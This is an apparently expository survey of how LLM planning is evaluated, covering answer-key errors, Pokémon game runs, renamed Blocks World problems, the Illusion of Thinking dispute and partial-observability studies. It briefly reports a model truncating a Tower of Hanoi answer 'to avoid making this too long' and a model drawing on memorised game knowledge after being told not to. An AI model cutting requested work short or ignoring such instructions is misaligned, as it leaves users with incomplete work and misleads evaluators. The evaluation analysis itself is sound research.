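A test can also be run properly but scored wrongly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of everyday planning tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% of the trip-planning problems, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4%. The gap between these two capable models looks like an enormous difference in planning ability.

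When the researchers read the problems, they found that the answer key counts a day of travel as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. Suppose a traveller wants four days in each of three cities, with two flights between them. The trip takes ten days by the key's method and twelve by the models', so a model that counts each travel day in only one city will find a ten-day trip impossible. La Malfa and colleagues do not explain Gemini's score, but it would make sense if Gemini counted the way the key does. They also found calendar problems with several valid meeting times, of which the key accepts only one.

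In one study, researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan matched the answer key, then checked the judge by having it score the same results three times. GPT-5.4's success rate varied between scorings by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks, and by 12 points on the task of planning a day of meetings. On that task, GPT-5.4 had scored 85.3% alone and 81.3% when combined with the researchers' own planning system. This 4-point difference is a third of the variation between scorings, so the comparison can't establish which was better.

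La Malfa and colleagues add that a judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution. If the rules are precise, a program can check each step of a plan and accept any valid plan. Otherwise, people should try a sample of the problems themselves before anyone trusts the answer key.

### Comparisons with people

People and language models are often compared under different conditions. Karten and colleagues report that average players reached the end of their test in 1 hour 22 minutes and an expert in 18 minutes. The fastest language model they tested in their own harness, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. In that test, the game kept running between the models' actions, as it does for a person. The best-known public runs freeze the game between actions, so their times aren't directly comparable with these.

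A demonstration can also mislead when the system has already practiced the task. The winning entry in a 2025 competition on the same test finished in 40 minutes, about half the average player's time. It used neural networks that had been trained on that part of the game, so the result does not show that the system would beat a newcomer at a new game.

Comparing a model with a world record can understate its ability. In *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of play, to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The human record is about 40,435 frames. Record holders memorize and rehearse their routes, so taking four times as long as one of them is little evidence of how the model compares with an ordinary player.

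Even a typical human completion time can be biased. Observers of the early Claude runs often cited 26 hours for Pokémon Red, but a critic pointed out that the figure came from players who had finished the game and logged their times on a website. It leaves out everyone who gave up. A fair comparison requires recruiting people in advance, giving them the same information, timing rules and practice as the model, and counting those who don't finish.

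### Failures that prove less than they seem to

Kambhampati once gave the New York Times a block puzzle as an example of a problem models got wrong. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table. The task is to stack A on B and B on C without moving C. This can't be done, because A is under C and would have to end up above it.

In a 2024 online discussion, a commenter complained that the puzzle was needlessly hard to read. The commenter split it into shorter sentences and reported that Claude Opus then seemed to have no problem with it, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less reliable. But the commenter also changed the question from *how* to make the stack, which suggests that there is a way, to *whether* it is possible, which makes it easier to answer "no".

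Another commenter gave Claude 3 Opus the original wording, and it also answered correctly that the stack was impossible. So the failure may have depended on the model or the attempt as much as on the wording. But the explanation in that second success was wrong. The model wrote that C would have to move before B could go on top of it, but B can go straight onto C, and the obstacle is A. People could have cited this puzzle to show either that models can reason or that they can't, and it would have been weak evidence for both claims. A proper test would use several wordings, mix possible stacks with impossible ones, and check the plan or reason given as well as the verdict.

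The Tower of Hanoi has had a similar history. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in tests by researchers at Apple, Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight. The article calls it embarrassing that language models cannot reliably solve a puzzle that a bright seven-year-old can.

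The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven discs and 255 for eight. If Claude's only errors had been occasional independent slips, an 80% success rate at seven discs would imply about 64% at eight. The actual drop was far steeper, so something else must have gone wrong. The model may be unable to plan that far ahead, but a limit on output length or a tendency to cut long lists short would produce the same result. Asking for the moves in batches, or for a program that prints them, would help distinguish these explanations. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems without outside tools, and they reject the conclusion that language models cannot solve hard versions of the puzzle.

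### The Pokémon runs

In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming attempts by Claude, the company's model, to play Pokémon Red. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Independent developers built similar streams for GPT and Gemini, and according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, they later received some support from the labs. The game suits Hershey's purpose because it requires thousands of connected decisions, while most benchmarks consist of separate questions. Many people came to use it to rank models, for which it is much less suitable.

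The three streams had different harnesses. Karten and colleagues describe them as they were in mid-2025:

| Stream | What the model received besides a screenshot | Tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Its location, the squares it could walk on, the state of its team | Route finder, files of notes |
| GPT | The state of its team, money, the colours of map squares | Buttons, a small map it built itself, list of goals, notepad |
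| Gemini | Positions of objects, the type of each square and whether it was passable | Route-finding agent, code it wrote and ran, notepad, map markers |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of the three to finish a game, completing Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025 after 813 hours. The developer changed the harness during the run whenever difficulties arose. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, also describes a second run that took 406.5 hours, using a newer version of the model and a finished harness that stayed fixed. The model, the harness or chance could explain why the second run took half as long. Claude Sonnet 4.5's times in the Emerald test differed by more than a factor of three when nothing had changed. The harness also read the game's memory and turned it into text, and the model did about as well when the developer removed the images for part of the run, so Gemini wasn't really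 playing from the screen.

Comparing runs by steps instead of hours is also unreliable. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, while an earlier Claude used 35,000 actions on a small part of the game. But Karten and colleagues point out that the projects have no shared definition of a step, action or turn, and one step may be a single button press or a long sequence of them.

Claude finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, with Opus 4.7. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* mainly credits better vision, because this model could see the switches in Victory Road. It also lists changes to the harness, including a zoom tool, a way to store screenshots, and permission to press more buttons per step. Other changes weakened the harness, such as removing a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. Luck may have helped too. Earlier Claudes had often escaped from caves with a move called Dig,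 which reset the puzzles inside, but this one happened to throw away the item that teaches it. Nobody had run the older models in the new harness, so there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed. Gemini had finished a Pokémon game in a comparable harness about two months earlier.

All the models had also learned a lot about the game in training. The same account says the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude because Gemini had memorised which tree blocks the way out of one city. The models could apparently recall the plot and the rough location of important items, but not the solutions to individual puzzles, so their difficulties with those puzzles are more informative than their progress along the main route.

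In March 2026, Karten and colleagues reported that models without a harness completed effectively none of their Emerald test. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. This seemed to answer the complaints about harnesses, although the two games are different and even a minimal harness has to manage a long history somehow. Still, the earlier failure was clearly weaker evidence about what later models could do than it might have seemed. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of attempts, the number of steps or the cost.

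In July, the blogger qingze partly replicated the run in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Fable 5 received screenshots, a button tool and its own notes and summaries, and it won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. qingze told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. But at turn 78, 141 turns before the game mentioned "Oak's Parcel", the model wrote in its notes that it would have to collect the parcel from a shop in the next city and deliver it. The game was a Chinese translation, but the model's notes used the English names of places and characters. Restricting what the model saw therefore did not stop it from using what it remembered about the game.

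With the same harness, Fable 5 could not get past an early road in Pokémon Crystal in 763 turns, despite starting over three times. The blogger thinks the model did well in FireRed because it remembered that game in more detail. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only one session per game, and the games have different maps and graphics. A model that remembered both games equally well could still have got stuck on a hard stretch of road.

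*SpeedrunBench* improves on the streams by giving several models the same task and measuring how quickly they finish. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, so a test that recorded only success would rate them equal. But Opus 5 was nearly twice as fast as GPT-5.6-sol, which took 283,474 frames, and three times as fast as Grok 4.6, which took 477,140. Each model had only one run, though, so even gaps this large could shrink or reverse on a second attempt.

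For many purposes, a run of tens of thousands of steps is closer to one observation than to thousands, because the steps depend on each other. A single good or bad note can determine how thousands of later steps go. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a Victory Road switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. In one of the blogger's early tests, a small model wrote that it could not move in any direction, and then relied on this note for more than 1,800 turns.

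More runs would show whether the result was luck, but not whether the model was relying on its memory of the game. To test for memory, the blogger proposes using the same harness on a version of the game with an altered map, or on a fan-made level for which nobody has written a guide. On the altered map, a model that relied on its memory of the original would head for a city that is no longer there.

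## Whether planning survives unfamiliar names and larger problems

If a problem states every fact, a planner's failure cannot be due to missing information. Researchers have altered such problems to find out what a model's success depends on. Some replace the names, which makes no difference to a program that works from the rules alone, and others make the problem larger.

### One problem in three vocabularies

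Most of the renaming experiments use Blocks World (also written Blocksworld), the block-stacking problem introduced earlier. A single hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack one block on another, or unstack it. The hand can lift a block, or place another on it, only if the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

Suppose the blue block is on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks stand beside them, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The shortest plan has four actions. Here it is in ordinary words and in two obfuscated versions:

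| | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn object_1 object_2 |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | Object c craves object b | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn object_2 object_1 |
| Action 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
| Action 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
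| Action 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| Action 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 |

The rules in the prompt use the same vocabulary. In the misleading version, for example, "feast" requires that the first object craves the second (one block is on another), that the first object has "province" (the upper block is clear), and that there is "harmony" (the hand is empty).

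A symbolic planner keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. To try an action, it checks that the facts the action requires are on the list, then deletes and adds facts according to the action's definition. Changing every name consistently leaves the planner with the same search, because each state of the old problem has exactly one counterpart in the new one, with the same actions available. For this reason, Drew McDermott introduced problems with obfuscated names into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the programs entered did not depend on knowledge about particular kinds of problem.

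Language models are trained on a lot of text about blocks and hands, so a model may not need the stated rules to avoid lifting a covered block. Unfamiliar names remove this help. A lower score then shows that the model was relying on the familiar names, but a person would lose the same help, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model cannot plan.

### From GPT-4 to o1

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around such problems. Its main set has 600 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks. Given one solved example, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 206 of them (34%). When it only had to predict the state of the blocks after a given series of actions, it was right 32% of the time, so the best model available in 2023 could not reliably keep track of five blocks even when it had no decisions to make. In a replanning test, GPT-4 was told that a block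 in the hand had unexpectedly ended up on top of another one, and it produced a valid new plan in 48% of cases.

GPT-4 solved far fewer planning problems when the names in them were changed. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, reports that GPT-4, without an example, solved 210 of the 600 problems in ordinary words, one with misleading words (a version called Mystery Blocksworld), and none with random strings. One solved example raised the last two scores only to 26 and 12. Of 50 people given one ordinary problem each, 39 found a valid plan. The study did not test people on the renamed versions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is peculiar to language models.

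A follow-up test makes the unfamiliar vocabulary a less convincing explanation on its own. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a prompt that contained a complete key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into blocks. GPT-4 could in principle have translated each problem, solved it as well as it solved ordinary Blocksworld problems, and translated the answer back, but it solved only 10%.

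The same paper tested o1-preview in September 2024. The model solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems (98%), 317 of the Mystery versions, which use misleading words (53%), and 224 of the versions with random strings (37%). The researchers had created the random version partly in case the older Mystery problems had leaked into the training data. But they also changed the prompt format, so the gap between 53% and 37% does not measure leakage.

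o1-preview failed on most larger problems even when they were stated in ordinary words. It solved 26 of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions. The preview version seemed to have a limit on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered this score.

One of the answers printed in the paper is a failed plan for reordering a tower of six blocks. The fourth of o1-preview's 22 actions puts block b on block c, which is impossible because block e is still on c. If the model had put b on the table instead and left out the next two actions, the rest of its plan would have worked. Its general approach was sound, but it lost track of what was on top of c. A validator correctly rejects the whole plan, so a score of 24% doesn't show how many of the failures were near misses like this one.

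### Competition problems

By 2026, the results had changed. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (kinds of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocks World problems had between 5 and 477 blocks. The models received each problem in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning, and had one attempt and no tools. The program VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

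| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Like earlier models, GPT-4.1 lost all its successes when unfamiliar names replaced the familiar ones. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6%. These last two results are hard to reconcile with the view that models depend on familiar words to plan.

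They could still depend on familiar structure. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working and found that it often recognised a domain despite the random strings. For example, it could identify Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the way the actions fitted together. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four:

| Domain | Recognised? | Original names | Random strings | Scorpion Maidu |
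|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (an elevator carries passengers) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (vehicles explore a planet) | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
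| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

The model's total score fell by seven both in the domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and in the others, from 141 to 134. If recognising the domain had kept the score up, the model should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise. However, a model could benefit from having seen a domain without naming it in its working, and all eight domains are public. A domain with newly invented rules would be a stricter test than an existing domain with new names.

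Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems overall than the planner Scorpion Maidu, but it did better in four domains and worse in the other four, so the overall winner depends on which domains are included. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. It is safer to conclude that the best model solved about as many of these problems as the best planner, which is remarkable given that GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner.

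### Renaming a little at a time

If the ordinary and disguised problems are different, the disguised ones may simply be harder. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, avoided this by using the same 40 Blocks World problems throughout and replacing a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens. A predicate is a property or relation, such as being clear or being on another block. Renaming did not change the length of each problem's shortest plan.

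Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced, 37.5% with three quarters replaced and 40% with all replaced. It never refused to answer. Its failures came from malformed actions and actions whose requirements were not met.

With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring levels mean little. The overall fall from 27 solved problems to 16 is more convincing, but some of it may come from the model miscopying strange tokens, because the scoring program rejects any plan that contains an unknown action name. The problems were also easy. In the pool of 126 they came from, half could be solved in four actions or fewer, and 15 needed no action at all. The experiment clearly shows that names affect this model's performance, but it can't show how much they affect newer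 models. Corrêa and colleagues' results are a much better guide to that.

Debnath and colleagues also found that the problems that are hard for a planner need not be the ones that are hard for a model. They estimated the length of the shortest plan using the old shortcut of assuming that actions never undo anything. The average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.93 across three domains. But Qwen solved almost no problems in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane, however short the plan was.

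### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, an argument began over what it means when a model fails on a large problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study behind the Tower of Hanoi results discussed earlier, had tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size. The other three puzzles were Blocks World, River Crossing, and a game in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

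On every puzzle, each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models' reasoning got longer and then shorter, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

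*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, was the best-known reply. It correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and that the study had counted these cases as failures by the models. It also argued that models understand the Tower of Hanoi but decline to list every move. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and they nearly always got it right.

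The last two objections are weaker. Lawsen's own estimate is about ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disc solution, yet most models failed with fewer than nine discs. The program is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model can write it from memory. Lawsen also acknowledges running too few trials for a proper statistical test.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised the paper. They dropped River Crossing with more than five pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs, and added a reply to their critics. Their best point is that with eight discs, the first mistake typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that had merely cut its answer short would have left a correct but unfinished list. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with ten, which is odd if it was following the same procedure for both.

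They also reported that supplying an algorithm did not help with the checkers puzzle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model still had to do the search. The checkers algorithm is only to try each legal move and go back after a dead end, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm specifies every move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs, often moving them back and forth legally without making progress. Output length therefore cannot fully explain the failures.

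River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A simple routine solves this version in 197 crossings. One pair takes another pair across, comes back and repeats, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where that routine is impossible and few sequences work. It had little difficulty with two-person boats, which are used in the three-pair puzzle behind Shojaee and colleagues' revised claim about River Crossing.

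The Tower of Hanoi result holds up, at least for models from the first half of 2025, but the River Crossing result mostly does not. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a model can repeat an easy routine for 200 moves and still fail a much shorter puzzle that requires a search.

### Losing count in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses Sokoban puzzles that require no search. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player near one end, a goal at the other and a single box in between. The player has to push the box to the goal, so the solution is to repeat one move the right number of times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the models received them as rows or columns of keyboard characters.

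DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B did well on short corridors, got consistently worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and failed almost completely on long corridors. Monti and colleagues suspect that the models lose count, because even a small chance of error at each square adds up over a long corridor. Losing count does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares, which they suggest may be due to memorisation. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, they found that the models' working kept getting longer as the problems grew.

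GPT-5-mini was then given a conventional planner. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and the planner used that description to find a solution. This helped only modestly, although any competent planner can solve a correctly described corridor. The model's PDDL contained syntax errors in just 7 runs. Far more often, it was syntactically valid but described the wrong corridor, so the planner's solution stopped short of the goal. Results were worse for vertical corridors, which spread over many lines of text, than for horizontal ones.

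Monti and colleagues' planner experiment suggests that the models misread the map. This is narrower than their own interpretation, which is that there may be a fundamental limit on how far ahead models can plan. Numbering the squares, which they propose for future work, would be the simplest check. GPT-5, a larger relative of one of the models they tested, produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions for one of Corrêa and colleagues' elevator problems. The description of that problem named every floor and passenger, so the model did not have to count characters to locate anything.

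### Cost and guarantees

Conventional planners are much faster and cheaper. Fast Downward, a widely used one, solved all 600 problems in the PlanBench set on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner is the better choice for a problem already written in PDDL.

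That settles which tool to buy, but it isn't evidence about whether the model plans, because a model could plan slowly and expensively. How long the models work on each kind of problem is slightly more informative. o1-preview took 83 seconds on problems with misleading words and 111 on those with random strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were removed. We would expect this from a model that has to work through the rules when it can't rely on the words, though longer reasoning isn't necessarily better.

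Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocks World, unstacking everything first gives a valid plan with at most four actions per block, whereas finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. A high score on their test therefore does not show that a model can find the shortest plan. But the planners in the comparison were also looking for any valid plan, so the lack of an optimality guarantee is no reason to rank the models below them. Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues' Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the checker accepted any solution. This made the test unfair, because a model that followed the instructions was attempting a harder problem than it needed to solve.

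In practice, the more important guarantee is that a planner does not output an invalid plan. A model may confidently output one, so the user needs a validator to detect it. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by adding an impossible condition to the goals of 100 Blocks World problems. o1-preview correctly reported that 27 had no solution, gave an empty plan for 19, and gave a full plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the familiar names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Corrêa and colleagues' scores count valid plans found, so they do not show whether newer models are better at recognising unsolvable problems.

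## Whether models plan for facts they have not observed

Hiding some of the facts makes a planning test harder to pass and harder to score. Most agent benchmarks count a run as a success if the agent eventually reaches the goal. Suppose an agent has to enter a building that may be locked. It can bring the key, which is contingency planning, or it can walk to the door, find it locked and go back for the key, which is recovery. Both runs count as successes, so a high success rate can't show that a model planned for contingencies.

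Testers can separate the two by asking for the whole plan, including its branches, before the agent observes anything, and then running that plan from every state the world might be in. They can also make recovery impossible. If the key is in an office that closes when the agent leaves, an agent that leaves without the key will fail whenever the building is locked. This works only if the agent has to prepare before it can observe what it is preparing for. An agent that can see a pit just before reaching it can avoid the pit by looking before each step.

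Preparing also has to be worth the effort. In the bridge example, a traveller who is 90% sure that the bridge is open should set out without checking. If mistakes in a test are rare and do little harm, a good planner will look careless because it has little reason to prepare.

### Assuming the layout or exploring it

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues compared the aggressive and conservative agents introduced earlier on 100 nine-room Coin Collector problems and 100 household problems. In each household problem, the agent had to move a named object to a named place, such as a drawer or a shelf, in a five-room home. The description left out how the rooms connected and where everything was. They tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but ran Gemini on only ten household problems because of their budget.

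The prompts told aggressive planners to infer whatever was missing and conservative planners to assume nothing. If the simulator rejected an action, the model saw what had happened and wrote a new plan from that point. Both kinds had 9 to 12 attempts at each navigation problem, depending on how many connections were hidden, and 20 at each household problem. In one condition, the aggressive planners also received ten statistics about the navigation problems, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them.

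A made-up problem of the same kind shows how this works. The player starts in room 4, and the coin is in room 7. Room 4 has a doorway north to room 6 and another west to room 9. According to the statistics, room 7 is directly east of room 6 in 81% of layouts, and room 1 is directly north of room 9 in 84%. In this particular layout, room 6 is a dead end and the coin is in the room south of room 9. On entering a room, the player sees its doorways and which rooms they lead to. (The study's conservative planners hardly ever walked into a wall, so their observations must have revealed something similar.)

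An aggressive planner acts on the 81% and writes the plan "north, east, take the coin." The move north works, but the simulator rejects the move east because there is a wall. Room 6 has no other exit, so the model's next plan goes back to room 4 and west to room 9. From there it has to guess again. North probably leads to room 1, so it picks south, which is right. The planner has used two model calls and had one failed attempt.

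A conservative planner has no basis for choosing between the two doorways. Suppose it also goes north. It sees the dead end, and its second plan is to go back through room 4 to room 9. There it sees the doorway to room 7, and its third plan is to go through and take the coin. It needs three calls and makes no failed attempts.

A contingent planner could write its whole plan before moving. It would go north and, if room 6 has a doorway to room 7, go through it and take the coin. Otherwise, it would return to room 4, go west and look for room 7 from room 9. The plan would need another branch in case room 9 did not lead to the coin either.

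In this layout, all three planners carry out the same five successful actions: north, south, west, south, take. The conservative planner's log is identical to the contingent planner's, even though the conservative planner had no plan for a dead end until it saw one. The two differ only in the text they write before the first move. Huang and colleagues' prompts asked for a plain list of actions, which cannot include conditions, so the study could not have detected contingent planning even if the models were capable of it.

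### What assuming saved, and what it cost

These are the navigation results when the models wrote the plans themselves, averaged over the three models:

| Planner | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, no statistics | Over 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conservative, no statistics | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |

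The aggressive planners with statistics made about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without statistics, they made only 13% fewer calls and failed far more often. Their failures increased with distance, from 1.9 per problem when the coin was two moves away to 4.2 when it was five or six, because longer routes require more guesses.

The success rates here are almost no evidence about planning, because the generous number of attempts guaranteed a high rate. A simple program without a language model, which filled in the missing connections in a fixed order and tried again after each failure, also solved all 100 problems. It needed 6.0 attempts on average, while the aggressive models without statistics needed 3.8, so the models did guess or recover better than the program.

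DeepSeek and Qwen showed a similar pattern in the household problems. Both solved at least 98% with either approach. Assuming reduced calls by about a third, but it raised failed attempts from 1.3 to 2.8 per problem for DeepSeek and from 0.1 to 2.7 for Qwen. These problems came without statistics, but objects were in realistic places, so a model could draw on general knowledge about homes. Gemini was tested on only ten problems, too few to add much.

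Success rates were lower when the model had to describe the household in PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional program. DeepSeek solved 75% of the household problems with aggressive descriptions and 63% with conservative ones, while Qwen solved 26% and 30%, respectively. In the navigation problems, DeepSeek's conservative descriptions failed almost entirely because they gave an out-of-date location for the player. The model had lost track of facts it had already seen, which has little to do with whether it can plan for facts it has not seen.

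Another condition let the model choose between assuming and exploring. Without statistics, DeepSeek and Qwen had 1.1 or 1.2 failed attempts per problem, far fewer than when the prompt told them to assume. With statistics, they needed about 2.5 calls, nearly the same as the aggressive planners. These two models apparently planned further ahead when they had statistics, without being told to. Gemini mostly assumed in both cases. This is modest evidence that models adjust to what they don't know, although they did so by changing the length of their plans and had no way to write a branch.

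### Probabilities treated as facts

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts, because the models' PDDL descriptions often included connections that the models had not observed but that the statistics made likely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a PDDL description of this kind either contains a connection or doesn't, so a model cannot write that a doorway has an 84% chance of existing. A perfectly rational planner that had to commit to a single layout would also favour the likely connections.

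In the error analysis, Gemini's descriptions led to moves that contradicted known connections 0.47 times per problem without statistics and 0.79 times with them. In some of these cases, Gemini had already seen that a connection was absent but added it back because it was likely according to the statistics. A planner that updated its beliefs correctly would never do this, because the statistics are irrelevant once it has observed that the connection is absent.

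The study can't show how models handle doubtful or wrong statistics. Huang and colleagues calculated the percentages from the same 100 problems they used for the test, so the percentages were always accurate. Every percentage was also at least 80 or at most 20, and a rejected move left the player in the same place, so it made sense to act on a likely connection. Acting just as confidently at 55%, or when a wrong move had serious consequences, would be a mistake, but the study did not include such cases.

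The conservative planners never received the statistics, so the 40% saving combines the effect of the information with the effect of committing to a full plan. Aggressive planners with the statistics made 33% fewer calls than aggressive planners without them, which isolates the effect of the information. A conservative planner could also have used the statistics to decide which doorway to try first, and might have kept much of the saving without the failures.

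### Newer models are good at recovering

Models have become much better at recovering from wrong turns. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) tested models in a loop of reasoning, taking one action and reading the result. GPT-4o solved 83% and GPT-5.1 solved 98.5% of 134 household tasks from the standard version of ALFWorld, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues adapted. Because the models chose a new action after every observation, they never had to prepare for alternatives in advance, so these scores measure how well they find things and recover.

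GPT-5.1 did much worse on Robotouille, a benchmark of kitchen tasks. It solved 63.6% of the ordinary tasks and 24.7% of those in which some actions take time and the agent should do other work while it waits. Song and Hoehndorf's own system, which uses a conventional planner, solved 71.2% and 41.3%. Delays make it harder to repair a plan one step at a time, but the tasks are also long and complicated, so we can't attribute the low score to a lack of foresight alone.

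The system handles unseen objects with placeholders. If a recipe needs a grill and the agent hasn't found one, the planner adds an "unknown grill" and plans as if the agent will find it. On seven text-game tasks, removing the placeholders reduced the average score from 1.00 to 0.27, because the planner cannot plan to use an object that is missing from its description. Removing the record of failed searches reduced the score to 0.64, and the system repeated 12 checks per run. Placeholders let the planner plan for objects it hasn't observed, but only by assuming they exist, so the plan doesn't cover what to do if there is no grill.

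### When a mistake ends the run

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses several small worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In the Lava world, a wall of lava with a single gap crosses a grid, the agent sees only a three-by-three area, and stepping on lava ends the run. The paper compares Qwen 3.6 Plus choosing each action directly with Pinductor, a system in which the same model writes programs describing how the world works.

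Pinductor gives a language model recorded runs and a description of the task, and the model writes programs that predict how each action changes the world and what the agent will then see. The system keeps a collection of guesses about the true state and gives more weight to those whose predictions match the observations. A planner uses this weighted collection, which is an approximate belief state, to choose actions. The system also shows the model where its programs went wrong so that it can revise them.

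The table gives the percentage of runs won, where each percentage is usually based on 30 runs. In the middle column, Qwen chose actions directly but could see the whole state.

| World | Qwen, partial view | Qwen, full view | Pinductor, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 10 | 0 | 83 |
| Four rooms with narrow doorways | 10 | 11 | 80 |
| Locked door and key | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Goal in an unknown corner | 23 | 50 | 83 |
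| Blocks, one column visible at a time | 50 | 97 | 60 |
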